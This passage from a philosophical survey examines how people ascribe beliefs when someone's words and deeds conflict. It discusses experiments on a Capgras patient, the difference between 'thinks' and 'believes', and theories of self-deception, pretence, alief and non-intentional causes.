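Rose and colleagues tested whether people follow either ranking when they ascribe beliefs by putting Don's story to American adults recruited online. In their first experiment, 121 people read that Don kept telling his friends, family and doctors that an impostor had replaced Katherine. Some then read that he went on living with her as before, and others that he refused to eat or go to the cinema with her, or to share her house or bed. Between 90% and 100% of each group said yes when asked whether Don believes (or thinks) that she is an impostor. His behaviour made no detectable difference, but with only about thirty people in each of the four groups, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

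The second experiment, with 202 people, varied how often Don spoke. He always went on living with Katherine, but in one version he called her an impostor once and never again, and in the other he said it every day. Each participant rated one statement about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| | Says it once | Says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
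| Don believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Don believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |

All of these differ significantly from the neutral midpoint except 0.19 and −0.35. When Don repeats himself daily, people ascribe the impostor belief to him more readily than the belief that she is his wife, despite his actions. Rose and colleagues conclude that what someone says can matter far more than what they do when people ascribe beliefs to them.

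The results in the left-hand column are hard to reconcile with a strict ranking. If any sincere avowal cancelled the evidence of behaviour, one avowal should have been enough. But people tended to deny that the Don who spoke once believes she is an impostor, and they ascribed to him the belief that she is his wife. A defender of W could reply that a remark he never repeats may have been a joke or a moment's confusion.

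The fifth experiment gives this reply some support. In it, 120 people read a story in which Don tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy, and nothing Don does counts against his believing it. Even so, when Don said it only once, average agreement that he believes it was slightly below the midpoint of 4 on a scale that now ran from 1 to 7, whether the story gave him a psychiatric disorder (3.53) or a passion for mystery novels (3.37). When he said it daily, the averages rose to 5.43 and 4.27. So people seem to give little credit to a single bizarre remark whatever else the speaker does, perhaps because they doubt that he means it. If so, repetition would matter as evidence of sincerity.

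### "Thinks" and "believes"

In the second experiment, different people rated the two beliefs, so it could not show whether anyone would ascribe both. In the third, 55 people rated both statements about the Don who speaks daily. Those whose statements used "thinks" agreed on average that he thinks Katherine is an impostor (1.63) and that he thinks she is his wife (0.70). Those whose statements used "believes" agreed that he believes she is an impostor (0.96), but not that he believes she is his wife (−0.50, not significantly different from neutral).

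Rose and colleagues take this to show that people regard delusional patients as having contradictory beliefs. That follows only if "thinks" is as good a test of belief as "believes". With "believes", the word philosophers use to state the problem, people ascribed one belief and were undecided about the other. Even the result for "thinks" is less clear than it looks. In the first experiment, that question was about what Don thinks "at least on some level". Anyone who understood the later statements the same way could agree with both by placing them on different levels. We also can't tell from two positive averages how many individuals agreed with both statements.

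The same philosophers, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, offer a theory of the difference in *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2015). They distinguish thin belief from thick belief and argue that ordinary people do too. In one of their cases, Stewart has understood the evidence from his physics class that the earth revolves around the sun, but he has always accepted what his parents taught him. The philosophers say that on some level he thinks the earth goes round the sun, but that we are ambivalent about whether he believes it. Don might similarly have two contradictory thin beliefs, only one of which is also thick.

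Other evidence suggests that "believes" and "thinks" differ in more than strength. *To Believe is Not to Think (2021)* reports that people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu routinely used different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, found a similar difference when the content of the belief stayed the same. Participants read about Adam, who rejects a rumour that his friend John stole money from a humanitarian organisation. In one version Adam goes by the evidence, and in the other he wants to be loyal. Across four such pairs of stories, people chose "believes" over "thinks" more often when the character had a motive like loyalty, and how certain the character seemed did not explain this.

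If "believes" suggests commitment, the word fits what Don insists on every day but sounds odd for his unspoken assumption at dinner that he is eating with his wife. That could explain why people hesitated to say that he believes she is his wife. But the two things they said he thinks still contradict each other. Participants counted both what Don says and what he does when the word was "thinks", roughly as the original rules A and N require, but came closer to putting his words first when it was "believes".

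The verb mattered again when people could choose another description. In the fourth experiment, 137 people could say either that Don thinks or believes that Katherine is an impostor, or that he is only imagining it. Of those offered "at least on some level thinks", 90% chose it over imagining, compared with 63% of those offered "actually believes". So people were nearly unanimous in the first experiment partly because they had no alternative.

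### Twenty-two countries

In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) repeated the first experiment in 22 countries, translating the story into 17 languages and analysing the answers of 5,554 people. When Don avoided Katherine, 91% said he believed that she was an impostor. When he went on living with her, 80% said so. The researchers propose that people everywhere may follow a rule like W. Under such a rule, once someone sincerely asserts that p, people disregard what that person does. They consult behaviour only if there is no assertion or its sincerity is unclear.

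The results are strong evidence against the idea that people ascribe a belief only when deeds match words, but weaker evidence for W. If people disregarded Don's behaviour once he had spoken, the two percentages should have been equal, but the share denying that he had the belief more than doubled, from 9% to 20%. Even the 80% who answered "yes" may have weighed Don's words against his dinners and found the words more convincing. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish this from disregarding the dinners altogether. It also did not let anyone answer "sort of", as Schwitzgebel would.

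The effect of behaviour varied by site. It was statistically significant at 16 of the 26, including the American one, which suggests that the first experiment in 2014 was too small to detect it. The effect was negligible in Israel and Switzerland, but ascription fell by 27 percentage points in Mongolia and by 34 in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. Rose and colleagues' site-by-site statistics imply that it fell from 70% to 48% in Iran, where about half of the participants denied that Don believes Katherine is an impostor in the version where he stays with her. Rose and colleagues allow that a minority, larger in some cultures than in others, may not rank what people say above what they do. That describes the results reasonably well, but it means that W is a common habit rather than a universal principle.

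Some of the variation may come from translation. Critics could object that many languages have no exact equivalent of "believe", and Rose and colleagues reply that they relied on standard translations. But changing "believes" to "thinks" altered the answers in English, so the choice of verb could have altered them in Persian or Mongolian too.

A bigger limitation is that they asked only about the impostor belief. W implies that Don has it, but so do the original rules A and N, which ascribe both beliefs to him. To test whether his words cancel the evidence of his behaviour, we would also have to ask whether he believes that Katherine is his wife. Participants in the 2014 experiments were asked this, and they agreed that he "thinks" she is. Don denies it every day, so they presumably inferred it from how he lives with her or from what they knew of the marriage, and his denials had not cancelled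 that evidence.

All 5,554 people also read the same story. Rose and colleagues reply that the story is based on a case philosophers have discussed at length, and that a critic should explain how it could hide the influence of behaviour. It may do so because Don only carries on with what he did before the accident. Readers can attribute that to habit, so it is weak evidence of what he believes now. Having him do something new, such as buying Katherine an anniversary present, would be a harder test. Rose and colleagues suggest trying religious belief and implicit racism next. A character like Juliet would be a good choice, because nobody could blame her bias on a brain injury.

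The rule itself also poses a difficulty, because W applies only to sincere avowals and we often judge sincerity by what people do. If a man says that the ice is safe but won't step on it, we may decide that he doesn't mean it. Rose and colleagues answer that we can often recognise sincerity without looking at behaviour, for instance from the setting of a conversation. In their informal poll, all 25 English speakers thought that Don was probably sincere, which is enough to apply W to him. But if behaviour may count against a speaker's sincerity, it still affects which belief we ascribe, at an earlier step. Someone who wanted to put deeds first could accept W and still reach nearly all the same verdicts by calling the inconvenient avowals insincere.

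### The case for deeds

The reasons for ranking deeds above words come mostly from cases in which talk is easy and flatters the speaker. Schwitzgebel describes Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He means it and tries to be nice to such workers, but he corners a man clearing tables in a diner to tell him that the work is just as valuable as writing philosophy. If he saw a labourer in a roomy aeroplane seat and an engineer in a small one, he might feel that something was wrong.

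As with Juliet, Schwitzgebel objects that letting sincere words determine what Daniel believes would make it too easy for him to credit himself with a belief in equality. He also argues that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy and should therefore refer to the most important thing it could plausibly mean, which is how a person acts and reacts in general. He suggests the word "judgment" for what people sincerely endorse.

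These arguments count against W, but they don't establish D. Schwitzgebel himself would not say that Daniel lacks the belief, because what people endorse matters too. On his dispositional account, Daniel is in between having the belief and lacking it. A few philosophers go further. Marley-Payne reports that Gertler counts only the states behind people's non-verbal behaviour as beliefs in such cases.

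D has a practical problem, because an observer who puts deeds first still needs the subject's testimony to find out which belief the deeds support. Don's dinners with Katherine are evidence that he believes she is his wife only if he wouldn't dine with an impostor. If he likes the supposed impostor, as DS did, eating with her fits what he says, and we would learn how he feels mainly by asking him.

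### Marley-Payne's case against favouring what people say

Philosophers who give more weight to what people say than to what they do often argue, besides appealing to intuition, that beliefs are intelligent states and that only the states behind speech and conscious judgment are intelligent enough to be beliefs. Marley-Payne calls their view intellectualism and examines two versions of the argument.

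In Tamar Gendler's version, a belief should change as soon as the evidence does. If engineers told the visitor on the glass bridge that it was cracked, she would stop saying that it was safe, but no reassurance stops her trembling. Gendler concludes that the visitor's words express her belief and that her trembling comes from something else, which Gendler calls an alief.

Marley-Payne answers with examples of people who are bad at revising what they say in light of evidence. Sam, a teenager, says he needn't work hard to get a good job. He would change his mind if his friends told him otherwise, but not if his parents did. Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. No description of the industry would change his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. Thinking harder doesn't always help. In a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts predicted results less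 accurately when they had to analyse their reasons first.

The states behind non-verbal behaviour respond to evidence. A baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land still runs to the right place, guided by what he sees. Ben turns back when he sees the diversion signs, and after a few wasted trips he might stop taking the old route. Shook and Fazio found in 2008 that white students who shared a room with a black student became less biased over time.

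The other version, from Stephen Stich, is about inference. Beliefs combine to produce new beliefs, and Stich thinks only states we can put into words do this freely. Marley-Payne replies that even those don't combine reliably. For example, someone who can easily spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny". Behaviour without deliberation also isn't always a reflex. When Ben drives his old route, he takes his dry cleaning because the cleaner's is on the way, and he makes a detour if he wants a bagel. He seems to combine the assumption that the bridge is open with other things he knows and wants.

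This argument is convincing against the view that only the states behind speech are sophisticated enough to be beliefs, but less convincing against the view that the difference is one of degree. In a commentary on the paper, Schwitzgebel points out that defenders could still argue that the intellectual side of the mind is substantially more responsive to reasons. Ben's words changed after one announcement, whereas his driving might change only after several mistakes. That could be a reason to give his words more weight, but not to ignore his driving.

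Marley-Payne thinks that the states behind what a person says and does are both beliefs, and he does not conclude that deeds outrank words. In his view, a person may believe something relative to one task and not another, much as Elga and Rayo make belief relative to conditions.

Keith Frankish, another commentator on Marley-Payne's paper, raises a problem for either ranking. Juliet's egalitarian view may lead her to campaign for fairer marking, and her bias may lead her to remark that some student isn't very bright. Sorting the evidence into words and deeds would group the campaign with her bias and the remark with her egalitarian view. Frankish thinks it is more useful to distinguish what Juliet does when she recalls her considered opinion from what she does when she doesn't, and if he is right, W and D both rank the wrong things.

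### Two roles for talk about belief

Part of the disagreement may arise because people ascribe beliefs for different purposes. Schwitzgebel distinguishes two roles. In the testimonial role, an ascription reports what someone would say, almost like indirect quotation. In the predictive-explanatory role, it helps to predict or explain what the person will do. Normally nobody has to choose between the roles, because if you believe that class starts at two, you will say so when asked and turn up at two if you want to attend.

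As with Juliet, the natural way to describe Daniel's beliefs depends on the conversation. If someone asks him whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, he would naturally say "yes", but two custodians gossiping about him could fairly say that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect. Daniel himself might agree with them at sixty, after years of bad jobs have ended his admiration for the elite.

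W suits the testimonial role and D suits the predictive one. A doctor who wants to know what Don will tell a colleague should go by his words, while Katherine should go by his habits when deciding whether to cook for two. Participants in the experiments had no such practical interest. They had just read about a man who kept telling people something extraordinary, and they may have taken a question about what he believes as a question about his opinion. If so, their answers show which role people adopt when they have nothing to predict. An experimenter could test whether people put words first in general by having them bet on what Don will do before asking them what he believes.

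Ascribing beliefs may also serve purposes other than prediction. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* contrasts Sally, a girl looking for her marble, with George, whose fellow conspiracy theorists hold that Donald Trump is secretly running the government. If Sally looks in an unexpected place, observers conclude that they were wrong about what she believed, but if George admitted that Trump was not in charge, his friends would probably accuse him of disloyalty. Their talk of what he believes partly serves to hold him to it, and a rule designed only for accurate prediction would leave out that purpose.

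### Whether usage can settle the matter

Studies of how people ascribe beliefs can refute claims about that practice. Several philosophers have said that the practice starts to break down in cases like Don's, but for most of the people in these studies it didn't, at least when they had to answer yes or no. Whether an ascription rule is justified is a different question from whether people follow it, and Rose and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that their results are not meant to discredit proposals to change the ordinary concept, but they lean towards counting a large departure from it as a disadvantage, partly because everyday psychology is so good at predicting and explaining what people do.

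That success is a good reason to trust everyday ascription in general, but it gives us little reason to trust W when words and deeds conflict. The record comes mostly from cases where they agreed, and in those cases W and D give the same verdicts. In Don's case, someone who ascribes only the impostor belief will wrongly predict where he sleeps unless they add a further explanation.

Usage is also less uniform than the 80% might suggest, since the answers changed with the verb, the frequency of the assertion and the options on offer. In cases like Juliet's, Schwitzgebel judges intuition to be "approximately a tie" between letting sincere endorsement settle what someone believes and requiring more. He therefore proposes to choose between the rules by their practical effects, which are also disputed. Gendler and others think that a biased person will be more open to change if we grant that she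 believes in equality and then point out how she behaves. Schwitzgebel finds the evidence on this mixed, and Marley-Payne adds that we should ask which description helps the people she treats unfairly. These effects may be good reasons for talking in a certain way, but someone who takes beliefs to be stored representations will say that they have no bearing on what Juliet believes.

Such a realist needs to know whether words or deeds are more reliable evidence of belief. A survey of how people ascribe beliefs can't establish this, just as a survey of patients can't establish which of two blood tests is more accurate. Which evidence is more reliable probably also depends on the topic. The fielder's running is a better guide than his words to where he expects the ball to land, but only his words are likely to reveal what he thinks about different sizes of infinity. Someone who takes belief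 to be a predictive pattern should likewise ask which evidence predicts best, and about what. Neither has grounds for a ranking that holds for every subject and proposition, which W and D both claim to provide.

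## Ascribing one belief and a different attitude

Don's words and deeds might be evidence of two different things, whereas a ranking treats them as competing evidence of what he believes. Perhaps his deeds show a belief and his words express some other attitude, or his words show a belief and something else produces his deeds. An observer could then use all the evidence and ascribe only one belief to him, without violating rule C.

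This response challenges A or N. If people can sincerely avow what they only pretend or imagine, A is false as it stands. If some other state can explain deeds as well as a belief does, N may still be true, but fewer deeds will count as evidence of belief.

Robert Audi, Tamar Gendler and Alfred Mele developed proposals of this kind for self-deception, and Andy Egan did so for delusion. Gendler also developed one for cases like the glass bridge.

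| Proposal | What the words express | What explains the conflicting deeds |
|---|---|---|
| Audi | A disposition to avow something, without believing it | An unconscious belief |
| Gendler on self-deception | Pretence | A belief, though the pretence guides some deeds too |
| Egan | A state between belief and imagination | The state guides action less than a belief would |
| Mele | A belief | A further belief that one may well be wrong |
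| Gendler on the glass bridge | A belief | An alief, which is an automatic, associative response |

### Avowal and pretence

Porcher quotes an example from Audi (1982) in which a woman called Ann is dying of cancer. Nobody has told her so, and she has avoided letting her doctor give a prognosis, but she knows more medicine than most people and is aware of her long decline. She talks of recovery and of her plans for the distant future. She seems sincere, but she speaks with too little conviction or too much, and often becomes depressed or anxious afterwards. Audi holds that someone like Ann unconsciously believes that she is dying, and that she is disposed to say, to other people or to herself, that she will recover, but doesn't believe it.

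This fits what Ann says, but Porcher objects in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* (2014) that self-deceivers often act on what they say, sometimes with dire consequences. A disposition to avow explains only speech, so it would not explain why Androvna ignores her symptoms, which is most of the evidence that she thinks she is well.

Gendler's *Self-Deception as Pretense* (2007) gives the other attitude more to do. A self-deceiver like Androvna would pretend, in the sense of making believe, that she is well, often while believing that she is ill. The pretence would feel vivid to her, as a belief does, and would motivate what she does in a wide range of circumstances. Gendler's argument that this state cannot be a belief, as Porcher sets it out, has two premises:

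1. A state of mind is a belief only if it aims at the truth.
2. Self-deception does not aim at the truth.
3. So the state that self-deception produces is not a belief.

Porcher replies that Gendler confuses a state with the process that produced it. A belief may aim at the truth, in the sense that it is faulty if false, even if wishful thinking produced it. Otherwise we would have to say that people who flatter themselves about their driving don't believe that they drive well. The philosopher David Velleman, from whom Gendler takes the first premise, allows that a man who thinks he is Napoleon could have deceived himself into a false belief. Porcher's reply seems right. It leaves pretence as a possible explanation but removes the reason for thinking it must be the correct one.

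Porcher also doubts that pretence can motivate people the way belief does. Someone who imagines winning a hundred million dollars might look at flats online to prolong the daydream, while someone who believes they have won might put down a deposit and quit their job. Neil Van Leeuwen has argued more generally that when imagining leads people to act, they rely on beliefs about their real situation. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone holds it to her ear because she believes she has a banana in her hand and is playing a game. If Androvna's pretence works this way, she needs to know at some level that she is pretending, and her avowals begin to seem insincere.

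Pretence could still help to produce the belief. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, keeps Gendler's idea as an account of how people become self-deceived, but rejects her conclusion that the resulting state isn't a belief. For example, Androvna might have pretended to her patients that she was well until she came to believe it herself. This is plausible, but she would then believe that she is well, and the same question about the will would remain.

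### Egan's blend of belief and imagination

Don's conviction resembles belief in some ways and imagination in others. He asserts it sincerely and can't drop it at will, as he could a daydream. But it does not respond to evidence and has little effect on how he lives, and he draws few conclusions from it. Egan proposes that patients like Don are in an intermediate state, which he calls "bimagination", with some of the typical features of belief and some of imagination.

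The philosopher Gregory Currie had earlier suggested that deluded patients imagine something and mistake the imagining for a belief. Don would then be wrong about his own mind as well as about Katherine. *Imagination and delusion*, on *Philosophy of Brains*, objects that people who take themselves to believe something usually come to believe it as a result. Currie therefore has to explain why Don's imagining doesn't turn into a belief once he mistakes it for one. Egan avoids this problem because he doesn't say that Don has misidentified an ordinary imagining.

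The blog post *bimagining, pimagining* (2016) objects that belief and imagination are not separate ingredients that a mind could mix. It argues that imagining is defined by its contrast with perceiving or believing something about the real world, and that only a creature that can do one can do the other. That may be true of the two capacities, but a single state could still have some of the effects of each, just as water can be lukewarm even though hot and cold are opposites.

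A better objection is that Egan's proposal isn't very informative until he specifies which of the state's effects are like those of belief and which are like those of imagination. If we are told that Don's state is belief-like in speech and imagination-like in action, we learn only that he speaks as if Katherine were an impostor and doesn't act as if she were. Schwitzgebel's in-between state had the same weakness, but Egan has more to prove than Schwitzgebel because he posits a particular kind of state and not just a mixture of dispositions.

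### Mele's account of self-deception

Mele thinks that we can explain self-deception without any unusual attitude. In Mele's account, these four conditions are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

1. The belief that p is false.
2. The person treats evidence about p in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than by some freak chain of events.
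4. The evidence the person has supports not-p better than p.

None of these conditions requires the person to believe not-p. Wanting p to be true can lead someone to misread the evidence, dwell on the parts that support p, or look for more evidence that supports it. Mele holds that this can happen without the person intending to deceive themselves or being aware that the evidence points the other way.

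He supports this with a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men. When the article described a milder danger, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. The obvious explanation is that the threatened women did not want to believe the article. We need not suppose that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it.

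Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, points out that the effect was small. On a six-point scale of conviction, the threatened women averaged about 3 and everyone else about 3.5. The women's wishes had reduced their confidence in the article without turning belief into disbelief. Lynch therefore proposes to define self-deception by conviction noticeably stronger than the evidence warrants. A self-deceiver who has only partly convinced herself would naturally have nagging doubts.

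Mele ascribes to Androvna the belief that she is well and the belief that there is a significant chance she is not. These beliefs do not contradict each other. A traveller can believe that her train will be on time and also that there is a significant chance it will be late. Porcher reports Paul Noordhof's worry that Androvna's belief that she is well would not survive long beside the other one. But the two ascriptions may describe a single degree of belief. Mele says that readers who prefer degrees can take believing something to mean having a degree of belief above 0.5. If Androvna is 0.9 confident that she is well, she believes that she is well and puts the chance that she is not at one in ten.

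Such a suspicion also helps answer another of Porcher's criticisms, that a wish alone gives nobody a reason to avoid evidence. An author who wants a journal to accept her paper will not avoid its letters unless she has some reason to think it might reject the paper. Mele disagrees because he thinks motives can bias people even when they don't recognize that what they want to be true might be false. But this disagreement doesn't affect Androvna's case if she already thinks there is a one in ten chance that she is ill.

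### What drafting a will shows

Porcher's main objection was that Androvna's will and farewell letters require her to be more confident that she is ill than that she is well, which Mele's reading does not allow. The objection assumes that people prepare for something only when they think it more likely than not, but most people who insure their houses against fire do not expect one.

Suppose drafting a will costs Androvna 1 unit of trouble and is worth 20 units if she is seriously ill, because it spares her family a great deal. If she is well, it is worth nothing for now. Write q for her confidence that she is ill. Drafting the will is reasonable when its expected worth exceeds its cost:

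20q > 1, so q > 0.05.

Making a will is worthwhile if her chance of being ill is above 5%. If she is 10% confident that she is ill, the will has an expected worth of 2 units, twice its cost, although she is still 90% confident that she is well. The calculation also suggests why a woman who never planned her finances should start now. A young doctor in good health might put her chance of dying soon at well under 1%, so a rise to 10% would make planning reasonable while she still believes that she is well.

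In general, if an act has a drawback of size c whatever happens and a benefit of size b if she is ill, the act is reasonable when q is greater than c/b. The invented figures below show how much the threshold can vary.

| Act | Cost | Worth if she is ill | Reasonable if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a will | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Writing farewell letters | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Giving up her practice | 15 | 20 | 75% |

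Besides spending money on paper and stamps, she would alarm her relatives, and she would feel foolish if she turned out to be well. Sending the letters would still be reasonable for someone who believed she was well. An act shows confidence above one half only if its drawbacks are more than half as large as its potential benefit. So we can infer a degree of belief from an act only if we consider what is at stake, and Porcher's objection omits this.

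Lynch makes the same point without numbers. A patient who is unsure whether she will survive might draw up a will in case she dies and book a summer holiday in case she lives. Her behaviour looks contradictory but is sensible, though she may be deceiving herself about her chances.

The calculation gives only a minimum, so it does not prove that Mele is right. A woman who was certain that she was dying would draft the will too. But we can now test Mele's reading. If Androvna is 90% confident that she is well, she should make preparations that require little sacrifice and refuse those that require a lot. If she gave up her practice to spend her last months with her family, that would be evidence against his reading.

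The same reasoning applies to an example that Gendler uses to support the pretence view. A man whose doctors have told him that he is terminally ill denies it and explains the diagnosis away. He then takes a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who did not have it. Gendler and Lynch both conclude that he really thought he was ill. Whether his choice supports that conclusion depends on how harmful the drug is. Suppose the cure is worth 100 units, the harm to a healthy person is 25, and q is the probability he gives to being ill. Taking the drug is reasonable when 100q > 25(1 − q), or q > 0.2, so a man who was 70% confident that he was well should take it. His taking it would show that he thought himself more likely ill than well only if the harm were at least as great as the benefit.

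### Acts that the stakes do not explain

Deflecting friends' questions takes Androvna little effort and spares her a painful conversation, so even a slight fear of cancer could explain it. Ignoring her symptoms is harder to explain. If she gave herself a one in ten chance of cancer, a scan would be useful because, although the cancer is incurable, it could tell her whether she needed to say goodbye to anyone. She might still prefer not to know, which would explain why she doesn't order the scan, but not why she misdescribes symptoms that a student would recognise. No weighing of benefits and harms makes her misdescription a reasonable reading of the evidence, so here Mele has to rely on his second condition, the bias, rather than on her suspicion.

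Lynch thinks that some cases of avoidance show knowledge of the truth. In an example of Eric Funkhouser's, Nicole insists that her husband is not having an affair with a certain woman, but goes out of her way to avoid the places where she would find them together. Lynch says that she knows the truth and avoids facing it, which he calls escapism and distinguishes from self-deception. He argues that her denial takes little effort and that she won't take any risk on its being true. But a detour also takes little effort. If the shock it would spare her is 20 times as bad as the detour, a 5% suspicion is enough to justify taking it. Funkhouser's balding man is a better example of escapism. He combs his hair over the bald patch and poses at careful angles for photographs, and it is hard to see how he could hide the patch so well if he merely suspected that it was there.

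Stakes can explain some of Don's behaviour too. If leaving his real wife would be a disaster and living with a pleasant impostor is only a little unsettling, he might reasonably stay even if he were 90% confident that she was an impostor. But then he should also be 90% confident that the real Katherine is missing. Calling the police would take little effort and might save her, yet Capgras patients typically don't call them. A difference in confidence can't explain why he doesn't call.

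### Alief and Albahari's test

Trembling would not help the visitor on the glass bridge if the glass broke, so it isn't a hedge against that risk. Gendler attributes the trembling to an alief, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to how things appear. An alief links a representation (a long way down), a feeling (danger) and an impulse (get off). Practice may slowly weaken the alief.

Gendler applies this account to every case in which people's reactions conflict with their considered judgement, including Juliet's. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, thinks that different cases need different treatment, and distinguishes the two states by their functions. Belief's function is to track how things are and, together with desires, to guide action, while alief's is to speed up reactions by preparing the body to act. An alief on its own can therefore alter the manner of an action but does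 not direct it.

This leads to a test in which the observer identifies the two conflicting tendencies and checks which agrees with the person's considered judgement. If it is the tendency towards p, the observer then asks how this person, given her desires, would act and feel if she believed not-p, leaving aside what she says and does on reflection. If she does act and feel that way, Albahari ascribes the belief that not-p as well. If the tendency towards not-p only modifies behaviour that a belief in p guides, it is probably an alief.

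Albahari compares two visitors to the glass platform, who both sincerely judge it to be safe:

- Sally steps onto it with sweaty palms and a grin. If she thought she was in danger she would be terrified and would get off, so her nerves are an alief.
- Fiona has a phobia of heights. She feels that her life is at risk and behaves just as she would on a platform that was about to give way. Albahari ascribes contradictory beliefs to her.

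Albahari also ascribes both beliefs to Juliet, because she treats her black students as someone who thought them less intelligent would. But Albahari ascribes only an alief to people who live by their egalitarian views and merely identify an ambiguous picture as a gun slightly faster after seeing a black face. When someone absent-mindedly flips a light switch though he knows the bulb has burned out, Albahari ascribes an in-between belief that the light works, because he corrects himself as soon as he notices.

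The test is useful because it relies on a whole pattern of behaviour rather than one reaction. It is less convincing when applied to Fiona. Albahari admits in a note that someone might leave the platform only because she dislikes being afraid, which would not show that she thought it unsafe. If Fiona also shouted at her children to come back, a belief that the platform was unsafe would be combining with her other desires, as beliefs normally do. But her fear would be enough to explain her own retreat if she happily photographed them from solid ground.

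Albahari says less about Don and Androvna, because on this account sincere judgement is evidence of belief only if it is part of a generally rational pattern of thinking. Albahari speculates that some clinical delusions are in-between states and that some self-deceivers believe only what their behaviour shows.

### Beliefs that serve other ends

The word "belief" may cover more than one attitude, with one kind tracking the truth and another expressing loyalty, faith or identity. Vesga and colleagues tested whether ordinary people make this distinction when they ascribe beliefs. They examined whether people chose "thinks" or "believes" to describe a character, whether people found it natural to put a probability on his belief, and whether people said that he "decided to believe that" something was so or "decided whether to believe" it.

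Their first study had 383 participants and included the stories about Adam and the rumour. People who read about a motive like loyalty were less inclined to put a probability on the belief and more inclined to say that the character had decided to believe it. How certain the character seemed did not explain the difference, just as it had not explained the choice of verb.

A second study, with 721 participants, tested the reverse inference. In one version, Alex tells a survey company that there is alien life on earth, and Blaine says that there is a 98% chance of it. Participants thought Blaine was more likely than Alex to follow the evidence and to change his mind if it contradicted him. They drew a similar conclusion about someone who said "I think" rather than "I believe".

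The third study asked some of its 740 participants whether Alex or Blaine had anonymously given $1,000 to research on defending people against aliens, and others which of them had become a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. The donation achieves its purpose only if there are aliens, whereas a spokesperson can make his views known even if there are none. Participants were more inclined to credit Blaine with the donation than with becoming a spokesperson. But on average they thought Alex was more likely to have done either, probably because he sounded more certain. So they expected a belief expressed in Alex's way to have less effect on what someone does when the truth matters, but still some effect.

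These results concern how people think about minds, and Vesga and colleagues claim only indirect support for the view that minds contain two kinds of belief. The distinction might also help explain someone who professes a conspiracy theory among friends but never acts on it when alone. It does little to explain Don's case, because his claim about Katherine doesn't win him friends or express loyalty.

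### A discovery or a new name

Vesga and colleagues consider the suggestion that only the attitude that tracks truth should be called belief. They suspect that if a critic grants that the other attitude exists and works differently, the disagreement is "merely terminological". The same suspicion applies to every proposal that replaces one of two contradictory beliefs with something else. Suppose we say that Androvna believes she is dying and pretends she is well. This removes the contradiction, so Rule C no longer causes difficulty. But the belief gives her a reason to draft the will and the pretence gives her a reason to put it off, so the explanation still doesn't let her friend predict which she will do.

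To close the gap, a theorist has to say what the other attitude does that a belief would not, beyond producing the behaviour that prompted the proposal. Audi's avowals do this poorly, because saying that Ann is disposed to say she will recover adds almost nothing to an explanation of why she says it. Gendler's pretence could do better, because people usually stop pretending when it would harm them. If Androvna kept up her optimism in conversation but abandoned it whenever a decision about money or treatment depended on it, that would be evidence of pretence. If she kept it up even then, the supposed pretence would be guiding her decisions as a belief would, and refusing to call it a belief would be a choice of words. Christoph Michel and Albert Newen, whom Porcher cites, point out that Gendler's pretence has to resemble belief enough to explain the self-deceiver's confidence, and resemble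 imagination enough not to conflict with what she knows.

Alief has the best claim to be a discovery. Ascribing it to the visitor supports the predictions that reassurance won't stop her trembling and that repeated visits might. It can also be ascribed where there is no conflict, as when someone jumps out of the way of a car before having time to think. Albahari cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's research as independent evidence that such responses exist, but also notes that some philosophers doubt whether alief is a distinct kind of state. Saying that the visitor is afraid of heights supports much the same predictions without requiring a new kind of attitude.

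## Explaining the conflicting behaviour by a cause that is not a belief

Fear of heights is one of many causes that can move a person without giving her a reason. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, illustrates the difference with hunger. A desire for food gives a man a reason to go and get some, and it also makes his mouth water. We can ask what he hoped to achieve by going to the kitchen but not by salivating, so his desire is a non-intentional cause of the salivating.

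If a cause of this kind explains part of what Don or Dr Androvna does, rule N does not apply to that part, and one of the two contradictory beliefs may lose its support.

### Where a belief comes from and what it does

People who appeal to non-intentional causes may be making either of two claims:

- The origin claim: a non-intentional cause produced one of the subject's beliefs.
- The behaviour claim: a non-intentional cause produced some of the subject's behaviour.

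Only the behaviour claim removes evidence for a contradictory belief. Lynch describes a case that shows why. In 2008 an Irish court sentenced Sharon Collins to six years in prison for conspiring to murder her wealthy partner, PJ Howard, and his two sons. The evidence against her included her emails to the man she had hired and traces of the poison ricin in his possession. Howard refused to believe she was guilty. He defended her character in court, kissed her as he left the witness box, and later paid private investigators to verify her story.

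Suppose Howard's wish for Collins to be innocent caused him to believe that she was. It was still a belief, and it explains the kiss and the investigators' fees. If he had also quietly changed the locks, that would have been some evidence that he thought her guilty, whatever had caused his belief in her innocence. Baghramian and Nicholson similarly separate the process of self-deception from the state it produces in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*.

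### Mark Johnston's tropisms

In *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, the philosopher Mark Johnston (1988) proposed an influential version of the origin claim. (He is not the Johnston who wrote about the smoker.) He called the cause a mental tropism, a term from botany. *Perceiving Plants* defines a tropism as an oriented response to a stimulus. An oat seedling lit from one side will in time bend towards the light, and if the light moves to the other side, the seedling will bend that way instead.

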